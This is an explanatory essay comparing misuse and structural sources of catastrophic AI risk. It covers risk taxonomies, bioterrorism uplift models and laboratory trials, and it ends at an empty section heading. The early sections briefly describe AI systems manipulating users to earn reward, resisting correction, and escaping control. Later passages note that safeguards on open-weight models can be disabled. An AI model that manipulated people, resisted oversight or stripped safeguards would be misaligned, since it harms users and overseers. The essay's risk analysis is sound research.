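# Malicious use of AI or structural effects of AI adoption: which is the larger source of catastrophic risk?

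## What do misuse risk and structural risk mean, and what counts as a catastrophe?

Researchers often sort the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) by their cause. Misuse risk is the risk that people deliberately use AI to cause harm, such as a terrorist group using an AI model to help make a pathogen. Structural risk comes from incentives and from the spread of AI through companies, armies and governments. Competition or widespread reliance on AI can push well-meaning people towards an outcome that none of them wanted. Either kind of risk could in principle kill millions. Experts disagree about which is larger, partly because they differ on what belongs in each category and on how bad an event must be to count as a catastrophe.

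### Misuse, accident, misalignment and structure

Misuse already happens on a small scale. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review with contributions from more than 100 experts, describes scammers who clone the voice of an executive or a relative and persuade the victim to transfer money. In such cases the software works as designed, and the harm comes from the user's intent.

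Accident risk is the risk that an AI system causes harm by behaving in ways its makers and users did not intend. The standard example is a self-driving car that misreads the scene and hits somebody.

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals its developers did not intend. In *TASRA*, a taxonomy of large-scale risks from AI, Critch and Russell (2023) imagine an email assistant that becomes misaligned. The assistant drafts replies and explains to the user why each one is a good idea, and its training rewards it whenever the user sends a draft. Users send more drafts when the explanation makes them nervous about offending the other person, so the assistant learns to give advice that makes people anxious and secretive, although nobody at the company wanted that. Bengio and colleagues point to evidence that a training method in common use, which rewards a model for answers that people rate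 highly, may also reward it for manipulating them. Unlike a system that is only unreliable, such as a camera that misses a pedestrian, a capable system with the wrong goal could work against attempts to correct it, so many researchers now treat misalignment as a source of risk in its own right.

Structural risk arises from incentives and from many actors' adoption of AI, and it would remain if any single actor behaved differently. For example, a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models) may lose customers to a less cautious rival if it delays a new model for further safety tests. Its delay also wouldn't stop the rival from releasing a model. Such pressure on companies or states is called competitive dynamics. Structural risk also includes gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces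 their participation step by step.

Misuse and structural risk do not cover every source of catastrophic risk from AI. A system that escaped human control because of a flaw in its training could cause a catastrophe without a malicious user, and possibly without a race between developers. This third source, misalignment, could be larger than both misuse and structural risk, whichever of those two is greater.

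### The last step before the harm

Discussions of structural risk usually start from *Thinking About Risks From AI*, a short essay by the political scientists Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019). At the time, most analysts divided the dangers of AI into misuse and accidents. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that both categories direct attention to the last step in the chain of causes, either the person who misused the technology or the system that malfunctioned. The remedies then address that step too, through ethical guidelines for users and engineers, restrictions on obviously dangerous technology, and punishment for the guilty. The chain is often much longer, and an analyst who looks only at its end will overlook earlier causes and earlier chances to intervene.

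Their main historical example is the European railway system of 1914. Railway schedules interlocked, so a government that wanted to move its army to the frontier had to decide quickly and mobilise everything or nothing. On one prominent reading of the war's origins, this helped to start and widen a conflict that grew largely out of defensive decisions and uncertainty. Historians still argue about how much the railways mattered. If that reading is right, the railways contributed to a war that killed millions even though the trains ran as their designers intended and nobody misused them, so neither "misuse" nor "accident" describes their role.

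Zwetsloot and Dafoe distinguish structural risk from misuse and accident risk with a counterfactual test: they ask whether harm would have been significantly less likely if one agent had behaved differently. In a case of misuse, the chance of harm falls significantly if the malicious person has different motives or less access to the tool. In an accident, it falls significantly if the engineer is more patient or competent. When the cause is structural, changing any single agent's behavior leaves the risk roughly the same. They compare this to an avalanche, where it can be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving.

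Causes of this kind run in two directions. In one, AI changes the incentives that people face. Nuclear deterrence is the best-developed case. It depends on second-strike capability, a state's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, which in turn depends on missiles and submarines that an enemy cannot find. AI could analyze sensor data well enough to find them. A state that fears for its arsenal then has a reason to escalate first in a crisis, even if its aims are purely defensive. AI would have made the resulting war more likely even if no autonomous weapon or other AI system was used in it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe leave open how plausible this is. They see a similar mechanism in cyber operations. If AI strengthens attackers more than defenders, states will feel more pressure to break into one another's networks in advance and to escalate quickly. They also give the examples of monopolistic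 markets, the displacement of workers and the erosion of privacy, which are all far less severe than mass death.

In the other direction, existing incentives change how people build and use AI. One example is the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in early 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, which would have made the crash simply a technical accident. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the collision, but engineers had deliberately switched that brake off. They feared that an oversensitive system would make the car look worse than competitors' cars, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering closing the self-driving unit.

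A single engineer who insisted on keeping the brake might have saved the crash victim, but the fear of closure and the comparison with competitors would still have made it tempting to give up some other safety feature. The counterfactual test measures how one agent's behaviour affects the level of risk over many such decisions, so it is not a good guide to who could have prevented a particular event. A change in that behaviour may lower the risk a little or a lot, and critics have reason to doubt that the boundary is sharp. The case is weak evidence about catastrophe because it involved one death at one company.

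Legislatures, regulators and courts can change the incentives of every company in a country at once, but no authority can do the same for countries. Zwetsloot and Dafoe cite Bob Work, a former deputy secretary of defence, who expected the United States to adopt fully autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did and gained an advantage by operating at machine speed. A policymaker can therefore know that a system is prone to accidents and still feel unable to do without it.

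### Bostrom's types of vulnerability

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2019) describes both dangers for technology in general. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) and some grey (less so). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing what almost everyone strongly disapproves of, the world has no dependable way to solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary as widely as they do now. Most people pursue money, status, power or convenience, but a few, the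 "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them.

A **type-1** vulnerability exists when a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual, the people who would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves, makes devastation extremely likely. Bostrom gives the example of a world where anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. The more destructive a technology is, the less easy it has to be to use, and vice versa. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one bulky bomb, most cities would probably survive. If they could instead spend that year making a pathogen that kills billions after a single release, civilisation would probably not last long.

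In a **type-2a** vulnerability, powerful actors can devastate civilisation and have an incentive to do it. By the mid-1960s both superpowers had a reasonably secure second-strike capability, which nuclear strategists widely credit with stabilising the Cold War. Bostrom imagines a Cold War in which submarines were easy to track and missile launches hard to detect. Whichever side struck first would have survived more or less unscathed, or believed it would, and mutual fear could have led to all-out war even though both governments preferred peace.

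A **type-2b** vulnerability needs no actor with that much power. Many people each have an incentive to do something slightly damaging, and their combined effect is devastating. Bostrom imagines a planet where the same greenhouse gas emissions cause 15 or 20 degrees of warming instead of about three. Nobody there could wreck the climate alone, but each driver or factory owner would have ordinary reasons to keep emitting.

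The types differ in whose motives matter. Let *N* be the number of people or groups able to cause the disaster and *p* the share of them who would choose to. The expected number who act is *N* × *p*. In type-1 cases *p* is tiny, and the danger comes from growth in *N*. If *p* were one in a million, for illustration, ten thousand capable people would yield 0.01 expected attackers and ten million would yield ten. In type-2a cases *N* may be as small as two, but the incentives are strong enough to raise *p* among normal decision-makers. In type-2b cases both *N* and *p* are large, and the harm each actor does can be very small.

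Type-1 is the clearest case of misuse risk and type-2b of structural risk. Type-2a is harder to classify. Someone deliberately orders the first strike, so the last step looks like misuse. But another person in the same position would face the same pressure, so the cause is structural by Zwetsloot and Dafoe's counterfactual test.

Bostrom adds a **type-0** vulnerability for bad luck, in which a technology carries a hidden danger that its users discover too late. A similar case is the American "Castle Bravo" nuclear test of 1954. Scientists calculated a yield of 6 megatons, but the bomb produced 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute. Physicists had earlier worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, but correctly calculated that it would not. Suppose they had instead found a 1 per cent chance of ignition and needed another ten years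 of study to settle the matter. Leaders who feared a German bomb might have gone ahead with the test anyway. Bostrom would classify the resulting disaster as type-2a rather than bad luck, because rivalry led people to run a risk they knew about, which makes the race partly responsible for the accident.

None of this gives a probability for AI. Bostrom considers it an open question whether his hypothesis is true, though he thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

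### Where different classifications put competition

Later authors classify AI risks in similar ways but treat competition differently. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, give it its own category. Their four sources of catastrophe, with the underlying cause of each in brackets, are malicious use (intentional), an "AI race" (structural), organisational risks such as a weak safety culture inside a laboratory (accidental), and "rogue AIs" that people cannot control (internal to the AI system). The race includes companies that put profit before safety and militaries that hand decisions to machines because their opponents might do the same. Malicious use includes both terrorism and governments' use of AI surveillance and censorship to entrench their power.

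Critch and Russell classify risks into six types by accountability, based on whose actions led to the harm, whether those actors were unified and whether they acted deliberately. The two deliberate types are weaponisation by criminals and weaponisation by states. Three others cover technologies whose effects are bigger than their creators expected, technologies whose effects are worse than expected, and technologies whose creators do not care about the effects. Competition belongs to the remaining type, "diffusion of responsibility", in which no single institution is primarily responsible. Their real example is the "flash crash" of 2010, when share-trading algorithms from many companies interacted and took more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market within minutes, though people were able to reverse the damage. In their hypothetical example, the "production web", companies automate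 to keep up with competitors until the automated firms trade mostly with one another and no longer have a commercial reason to protect human well-being.

Bengio and colleagues divide risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Systemic risks result from widespread deployment of highly capable AI across society and the economy, and they discuss two, effects on the labour market and threats to human autonomy. They warn that the categories are not exhaustive and can overlap. They treat competition as a market failure rather than a category of risk, and discuss it in their chapter on risk management. A firm that invests heavily in safety may fall behind one that does not, and governments that see AI as strategically important face a comparable trade-off. Similarly, *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) separates misuse, misalignment and systemic risk, and lists competitive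 pressure among several "risk amplifiers" that make every category more likely and more severe.

These choices affect any comparison of totals. Suppose a developer under pressure from a rival releases a model with weak safeguards, and a terrorist uses it to start a pandemic. If competition is treated as an amplifier, the deaths count as misuse. Hendrycks and colleagues could assign at least part of the blame to their AI race category. Cyberattacks are also hard to classify, since Bengio and colleagues discuss them as malicious use while Hendrycks and colleagues discuss cyberwarfare between states as part of the race. A low total for "systemic risk" may therefore reflect how researchers classify competition rather than how dangerous they think it is.

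The terms can also mislead. In European Union law, "systemic risk" refers to large-scale harm from general-purpose AI, whatever its cause. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, notes that the EU's code of practice for such models lists cyber offence and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks as systemic, though most other authors would call them misuse. Chin also reports that authors often use "structural" in a second sense, for risks with non-linear causes, as when a small disruption spreads through a tightly connected supply chain and brings down the whole chain. Such a collapse may start with a single actor's mistake and involve no competition.

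### How bad is a catastrophe?

A catastrophe is harm on the scale of a million deaths or more, unless a study sets another threshold. Chin uses a similar threshold of "several million fatalities", but also counts severe disruption of the global social and political order. Grey and Segerie call a risk catastrophic if the harm would affect about a tenth of the world's population, some 800 million people today, and recovery would remain possible. Because their definition counts people affected rather than killed, mass unemployment that destabilised whole economies would qualify even if nobody died.

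Bostrom's threshold for the devastation of civilisation is much higher, at the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a drop of more than 50 per cent in global economic output lasting more than a decade. At present, 15 per cent would be about 1.2 billion deaths, over a thousand times the figure of one million. The influenza pandemic of 1918, which killed between 50 and 100 million people, would be a catastrophe on nearly any definition, but it falls well short of Bostrom's threshold.

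Some thresholds count financial damage as well as deaths, for instance a million deaths or $100 billion in damage. This makes the category considerably broader, because it could include a cyberattack that killed few people. It also requires a rule about what counts as damage, since the flash crash erased $1 trillion in share value on paper and most people never noticed.

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's ability to shape its future. Hendrycks and colleagues define it as a catastrophe from which humanity could not recover, such as extinction or a permanent dystopian society. Bengio and colleagues use "loss of control" to mean a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. This would also be an existential catastrophe if it were permanent.

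Chin, like most authors, treats existential risk as a subset of catastrophic risk. This works if "catastrophic" includes the collapse of a political order, but not if catastrophe is measured only by deaths, because people could lose all influence over their future and go on living, perhaps in comfort. An engineered pandemic would pass the threshold of a million deaths within months, but humanity might be able to rebuild. Gradual disempowerment might never cause a million deaths that anyone could date or attribute, yet it could be worse because nobody would be able to reverse it.

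## How could people with bad intent use AI to cause a catastrophe?

A deliberate catastrophe requires somebody to want mass harm, attempt it, succeed, and do enough damage. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, turn these conditions into a calculation. They multiply the number of people or groups who carry out a type of attack, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage that a success causes:

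expected harm per year = actors × attempts per actor × probability of success × damage per success

A companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), explains how to estimate these factors first for attackers who use little or no AI and then for attackers who have it. Only the difference between the two totals is risk that AI adds, since terrorists and criminals would exist without AI.

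As in Bostrom's type-1 vulnerability, the number of actors depends on how many people are capable of an attack and how many are willing. *How big are risks from non-state actors* treats these as separate questions. AI mainly affects how many people are capable.

### A worked example

Suppose, with invented numbers, that people make ten serious attempts a year to start a deadly epidemic, and that each has a 0.01 per cent chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds in a given year is about 0.1 per cent. If AI makes every attempt ten times as likely to succeed, the annual chance rises to about 1 per cent. Over twenty years, the chance of at least one success is about 18 per cent (1 − 0.99²⁰), compared with 2 per cent without AI. This assumes a constant annual risk, but the risk would probably vary because AI, defences and attackers would all change.

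Because the factors are multiplied, a tenfold change in any one of them changes the expected harm tenfold. The most important factor is therefore the one whose true value could be furthest from the estimate. In the example, if the uplift stays tenfold but the number of attempts a year is one instead of ten, the twenty-year risk is only 2 per cent, while a hundred attempts a year would raise it to about 86 per cent. An analyst who is unsure whether the number is one or a hundred knows very little about the total risk, even if the uplift has been measured carefully.

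When Murray and colleagues asked nine cybersecurity experts about one type of attack, the experts disagreed much more about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the amount of damage than about the probability of success.

An attack also has to be capable of catastrophic damage to count toward catastrophic risk. A type of attack that could never kill a million people adds nothing to the risk of an event that deadly, even if it succeeds every week.

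### Biological weapons

Biological weapons pass this filter most easily, because a contagious disease continues to spread after the attacker has stopped. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, applies a model with six factors to a single scenario, in which one person or a group of up to five engineers a virus and starts an epidemic. The model compares the present with a hypothetical future in which AI enables another 10 per cent of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helps people to plan an attack. It assumes no new safeguards. These are Righetti's central estimates:

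| | Biologists with doctorates and laboratory training | Other science and engineering graduates | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number worldwide | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Share able to make a virus in a laboratory, now | 20% | 1% | 0.1% |
| The same share with AI | 40% | 11% | 1% |
| Capable people per million who would try in a year, now | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| The same rate with AI | 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.02 |

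After allowing for practical obstacles such as police detection, the number of people able to carry out the attack rises from 89,000 to 981,000. The annual chance of an epidemic rises from 0.15 per cent to about 1 per cent. The risk grows sevenfold while the number of capable people grows elevenfold, because most of the additional people belong to groups that Righetti considers less likely to try. Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong records reviewed the work, and their median estimates were a little lower, rising from 0.1 per cent to 0.6 per cent.

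The ranges are very wide. Righetti's range with AI is 0.15 to 13 per cent a year. For science graduates, the highest plausible rate of intent is 100 times the lowest, while estimates of their current success in the laboratory differ by a factor of about 40. Righetti also expects further research to clarify intent less than any other factor, though governments with secret intelligence may know more about it.

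Righetti counts any outbreak with more than 10,000 deaths, so not every epidemic in the model is a catastrophe. He gives a central estimate of 2.5 million deaths, with a range from 100,000 to 10 million. But the model leaves out states, larger groups and weapons that do not spread from person to person, so the total biological risk could be higher.

### Ability and motive

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the frontier AI developer Anthropic, argues that AI could increase the number of attackers. Mass destruction takes both ability and motive, and he argues that the two may be negatively correlated. Someone who could release a plague is probably highly educated and disciplined, with a promising career and a lot to lose, while a disturbed loner who wants to kill many people usually lacks the skill. AI could break this correlation by guiding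 the loner through the work over weeks or months, much as technical support helps a customer repair a computer.

Amodei acknowledges exceptions, such as Theodore Kaczynski, a mathematician who evaded the FBI for nearly 20 years while carrying out attacks as the "Unabomber". Amodei thinks such people are rare and that their crimes become famous partly because they are so unusual.

Righetti estimates that biologists with doctorates are ten times as likely to have harmful intent as other science graduates, which contradicts part of this argument. Several experts Righetti interviewed thought that specialists are more aware of biological weapons as an option, and that people are more likely to try something they expect to achieve. If they are right, ability and motive are positively correlated. AI would still increase the risk, because other science graduates outnumber these biologists by more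 than a hundred to one, so Amodei's conclusion does not depend on his claim about the character of experts. But the increase would be smaller than if the people who gained the ability through AI were unusually violent.

A more serious objection is that hardly anyone wants to start an epidemic. Most terrorists want publicity or political concessions, and bombs are an easier way to get them. A disease may also kill the attacker's own supporters. Righetti estimates how often people would try to start an epidemic partly from past attacks. In roughly two cases over thirty years, the attackers might have chosen an epidemic weapon if they could have made one, which gives about 0.01 attempts per million science graduates per year. A comparison with attempts to assassinate American presidents gives a rate ten times higher.

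Amodei calls the gap between what AI makes possible and what violent people choose to do the best objection to his argument. He would bet that an attack won't happen as soon as one becomes widely possible. But he thinks relying on this gap would be reckless, because motives change, some terrorists are patient enough to plan for years, and the wish to kill as many people as possible only has to arise once.

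Righetti puts the present rate of attempts among science graduates at 0.03 per million per year. At that rate, someone would make an attempt about once every 330 years if 100,000 people were capable, and about once every 33 years if a million were. These attempts would not necessarily succeed.

According to *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019), several public figures and political scientists predicted in the years after the Aum Shinrikyo cult's 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway that terrorists would cause mass casualties with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons within five or ten years. Yet no terrorist had caused an epidemic by the time Righetti wrote. The long absence of such attacks counts against confident forecasts. It is weaker evidence about how many people would try if the work became much easier, because few people had the skill during that period.

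### Aum Shinrikyo and the anthrax letters

The cult Aum Shinrikyo is the best evidence of what happens when a large, wealthy organisation wants mass death. It had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995, and its leader, Shoko Asahara, came to believe that it should hasten the apocalypse. Danzig, Sageman and colleagues studied its weapons programmes with the help of insiders for *Aum Shinrikyo* (2012). Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* draws on that research, to which he contributed at an early stage.

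The cult Aum Shinrikyo spent millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. The head of its biological programme had done doctoral studies in virology, and another senior member was a medical doctor. Between 1990 and 1993 the cult repeatedly tried to spread botulinum toxin and anthrax, but apparently harmed no one. Its chemical programme was more effective, and its release of the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway killed 14 people. The cult's leader, Shoko Asahara, concluded that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their effort on biological weapons.

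Bleek thinks the cult most likely never obtained a dangerous strain of either bacterium. Even if it had, he expects it would have failed at a later stage, so removing one obstacle would probably not have been enough. This is good evidence that money, intent and some scientific training are not sufficient to produce a biological weapon. But it is only one case, and Bleek blames bungling as much as the difficulty of the task. The cult started production without evidence that it had a harmful agent, and it quickly lost patience with technical problems. An AI adviser might have caught the first mistake, but it's less clear that it could have made Aum's leaders more patient.

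The anthrax letters sent to American journalists and members of Congress in 2001 are the only other known case in which anyone outside a government tried to make and spread anthrax or an airborne biological weapon. The main suspect, Bruce Ivins, was a biodefence researcher with the professional training that Aum lacked. If he was responsible, he had both the ability and the motive without any help from AI. But anthrax does not normally pass between people, and letters to selected targets are a poor way to kill millions.

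These two cases support Amodei's claim that the combination is rare, but they are far too few to give a reliable rate. They also don't establish that experts are less dangerous than other people. Aum shows that a group may keep trying after repeated failures, which becomes more dangerous if AI makes each attempt more likely to succeed.

### Skill, materials and defence

Much of the skill needed in biology is tacit knowledge, which people learn through practice and find hard to write down. Danzig said of Aum that "you need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab" (CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011). A trained chemist, by contrast, could follow a recipe. If Danzig is right, an AI model that supplies perfect written instructions may do little to improve a novice's chances.

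Experts disagree about how strong this obstacle is. Some of the experts Righetti interviewed thought even a biologist with a doctorate would struggle with a virus outside their speciality, and pointed out that new students need months to carry out procedures under supervision. Others thought most novices could succeed with online courses. Critics of the tacit-knowledge argument say that much of its evidence comes from the 1980s and 1990s, and that laboratory methods have since become simpler. Experts whom the Federation of American Scientists (2026) consulted said tacit knowledge and uncertain biological data also make uplift hard to measure.

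In a survey that Righetti uses, people who work at the task for at least six months account for about 85 per cent of science graduates' expected successes. AI would therefore have to speed up learning a great deal to help anyone who gives up sooner. It may therefore be better to think of ability in terms of the time and resources a person needs to succeed, as *A call for a quantitative report card for AI bioterrorism* proposes, than as something a person either has or lacks. A persistent attacker might eventually find the same information without AI, but a tool that saves months of failure could keep less persistent attackers from giving up.

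Physical materials are another obstacle, which software alone cannot remove. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) points out that a design for a new toxin is harmless until somebody can produce and distribute it. This is why controls on chemical weapons focus on ingredients rather than information. Controls are weaker in biology. When Amodei wrote, no US federal rule required sellers of synthetic genetic material to screen their orders, and in one test most suppliers filled an order containing the genetic sequence of a dangerous virus.

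AI developers can also make misuse harder. Anthropic and some of its competitors run separate software that blocks answers about biological weapons, though Amodei warns that companies don't have to keep it. Anderljung and Hazell note that people with full access to a model can often disable its safeguards, so this defence offers limited protection for open-weight models.

Defenders will also have AI and may use it to detect outbreaks or design vaccines, but Amodei expects attackers to keep the advantage in biology for now. A disease spreads by itself, while detection, treatment and vaccination require organising huge numbers of people quickly, so he thinks much of the damage would be done before defenders could respond. Better air purification and protective equipment might change this balance, because they could slow an outbreak before anyone had identified the disease.

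More powerful AI could also make a single successful attack more damaging. Amodei's most extreme example is mirror life, organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in natural ones. Existing life might be unable to break them down, so they could spread uncontrollably. Nobody has made such an organism, and scientists are unsure how soon anyone could or what would happen if they did.

### Cyberattacks and autonomous weapons

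AI can increase all four factors in cyberattacks. It lets less skilled people take part, makes each attempt cheaper, improves the chance of breaking in and lets attackers reach larger or better-defended targets. Murray and colleagues modelled nine types of attack and found that the AI systems of 2025 raised the total risk in seven of them. No single factor accounted for most of the increase, and AI did not consistently help amateurs more than experts. They advise against using their exact figures for decisions, partly because they used language models to simulate expert opinion for most of the estimates.

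Murray and colleagues measure damage in money, and economic damage does not easily lead to mass death. In *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, Martin imagines hackers releasing a virus against one country's financial system. The virus spreads through the AI systems that banks, hospitals and armies depend on, and tens of millions of people lose access to money and essential services. To kill a million people, such an attack would probably have to cut a large population off from water, food or medical care for longer than emergency supplies lasted.

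Amodei worries less about cyberattacks than about biological attacks because cyberattacks are much less likely to kill people and defenders have a better chance of keeping up. An AI that can find a software flaw for an attacker can also find it for the software's owner. Anderljung and Hazell suggest that a defender who removed every flaw could in theory become invulnerable. Power stations and hospitals that cannot easily replace old software would benefit more slowly.

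Autonomous weapons reduce the need for willing soldiers more than the need for scientific skill. A ruler who orders a massacre today depends on people who may refuse. Amodei fears that a swarm of millions of armed drones could defeat any army, or follow every citizen and suppress dissent, without soldiers' cooperation. The same weapons could help a small group inside a government or company seize power. The obstacle is again physical, since somebody must build, power and maintain the drones. Anderljung and Hazell report concern that terrorists could use autonomous weapons, but an attack with a few dozen would fall far short of a catastrophe. A swarm large enough to kill a million people would, at least at first, need an industrial base that few organisations other than states have. Opposing armies would also have drones and defences against them.

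### Lone actors, organised groups and states

**Lone actors** have the most to gain from AI because they have no colleagues to supply the skills they lack. Righetti assumes that an individual or very small group has a budget of $10,000 to $1 million. The threat of prison does little to deter someone who expects to die or does not care about being caught. Lone actors can also be hard to find. In data Righetti cites, they remained free for an average of about 1,900 days after their first preparations, compared with 370 days for terrorist groups. But many are incompetent or reveal their plans, and few may have the patience to work alone for months.

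**Organised groups** can divide the work and pay for equipment. By one estimate, Aum spent about $60 million in today's money on weapons of mass destruction. The South African and Iraqi biological programmes cost an estimated $30 million and $80 million, so a lack of money alone doesn't explain why Aum failed. A group also has more members who might talk to the police. It often has a community it wants to protect, which is a reason to avoid weapons that spread from person to person, though a cult that wants to end the world has no such reason. Al-Qaeda and Islamic State directed their scientists towards weapons that don't spread this way.

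**States** already employ experts, so basic instruction from AI would help them least. They could gain more from new weapons, faster production and large numbers of autonomous machines. They also have far greater resources, and one estimate puts the cost of the Soviet biological weapons programme at $35 billion. But a government that attacks risks retaliation against its territory and population, and a contagious disease could spread back across its border. Amodei therefore thinks that even dictatorships might agree to restrict AI's use in biological weapons, though he doubts that most other international agreements on AI will succeed. Governments may also avoid a weapon that poorer countries could afford. *A call for a quantitative report card for AI bioterrorism* suggests that the United States may have ended its biological weapons programme partly because it gave those countries an excuse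 to start their own.

Deterrence can fail in a crisis, and when it does, states can do far more damage than anyone else. Martin considers war the largest of the dangers he examines, ahead of totalitarian rule and gradual social decay, though he bases his scores on intuition rather than systematic evidence. He also counts as misuse every catastrophe that results mainly from human decisions, including wars that begin because governments fear falling behind in AI. Many of those wars would be structural under Zwetsloot and Dafoe's counterfactual test.

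## How much has AI helped attackers so far?

The estimates by Righetti and by Murray and colleagues mostly describe what AI could do for attackers. The evidence of what it has already done for them differs by field. In biology, researchers have run experiments that compare people who use AI with people who don't. In computer security, there are hundreds of reports of real attacks, but hardly any measurements of how well the same attackers would have done without AI.

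### A laboratory trial with novices

The most direct test of uplift in biology is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial run in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. It enrolled 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions. 77 randomly chosen participants could use the internet and the leading large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI behind chatbots) from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that normally block dangerous answers turned off. The other 76 had only the internet.

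Participants worked alone and received goals but no instructions. Together, the tasks modelled the procedure for making a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as the product. The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks (growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus). Four people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), as did five without it (6.6 per cent). A difference of one person could easily be due to chance.

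Both rates were far lower than the researchers had planned for. In a companion survey, subject experts and forecasters with strong records had also expected AI to more than double the share who finished.

| Share completing the three central tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed when planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Predicted by experts and forecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
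| Observed | 6.6% | 5.2% |

So few people finished in either group that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that they would have had about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of completing these tasks, and about a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling. The main result is therefore weak evidence that AI made no difference, but much better evidence that it did not turn ordinary novices into competent virologists within eight weeks, since 73 of the 77 people with access to AI did not finish.

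The researchers also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they had not planned in advance. It estimates that AI makes success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The results are therefore compatible with a slight hindrance, no effect or a doubling of the chance of success. They fit poorly with the elevenfold increase that Righetti assumes a future AI would bring for science graduates. Small gains could still multiply over a long project, since making each of five independent steps 1.4 times as likely to succeed would make the whole project more than five times as likely to succeed. But for the three central tasks taken together, the model's estimate was only 1.3.

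AI did help people to start and to get further before they failed. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, more people completed the step with AI than without it, and the AI group successfully grew cells about six days sooner. This could matter for attackers who keep trying for longer than the trial's eight weeks.

The failures are also relevant to the dispute about tacit knowledge. Growing cells takes the kind of hands-on skill that Danzig considered essential, yet 55 per cent of the participants without AI managed it. Assembling DNA proved much harder than expected. In that task, the models often produced wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Better models may make fewer of these mistakes, and Hong and colleagues note that newer, specialised systems already do. They also warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

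Participants may also have used the models badly. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. More skilled users might have benefited more, but participants who used the models more were not more successful at growing cells, the only task in which enough people succeeded to check for this relationship.

The trial left out some of the work an attacker would have to do, such as obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory and combining the separate tasks into one project. Even the people who completed every task had not shown that they could make a virus on their own.

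### What newer models add

Nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models. The newer evidence comes mostly from tasks done on a computer, where AI makes a larger difference. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review article, describes a study in which novices attempted eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity. Those who used LLMs were 4.16 times more accurate than those who had only the internet. The review also suggests that people with basic university training in biology may benefit more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers.

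*ABC-Bench* (2026) tests AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks using software tools. Leading models matched or exceeded human experts at work that combines biology with programming. In a separate demonstration, an OpenAI model wrote and ran the instructions a laboratory robot followed to assemble DNA. Such robots could eventually replace some of the manual skill that novices lack, at least for those with access to one.

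A small trial by the developer Reflection points the other way. Before releasing its model Beam, the company tested whether Beam helped novices plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus more than a rival model, Kimi K3, did. Nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) concludes that neither model gives novices material uplift, but the trial can't support that conclusion. It had few participants and one extreme result, and comparing two models doesn't show how much either adds to an internet search. Reflection is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models.

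For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters in 2025 how greater LLM capabilities would affect the risk of an epidemic. The median specialist put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3 per cent. This rose to 1.5 per cent on the assumption that LLMs reach several capabilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting.

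These figures are of the same order of magnitude as Righetti's central estimates, though the two studies count different kinds of epidemic. Both sets of estimates depend on judgement about events nobody has observed.

Hong's trial gives some reason to doubt the fivefold increase. The researchers chose models partly for their high scores on tests of this kind, including one in virology, yet the models helped novices only modestly in the laboratory. If good test results do not translate into practical help, a model could reach the capabilities in the forecast without raising the risk as much as the specialists expected. But the trial recruited only novices, and nobody ran the same experiment with trained biologists. A biologist who can recognise a wrong answer might gain considerably more.

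### Biological research on Anthropic's platform

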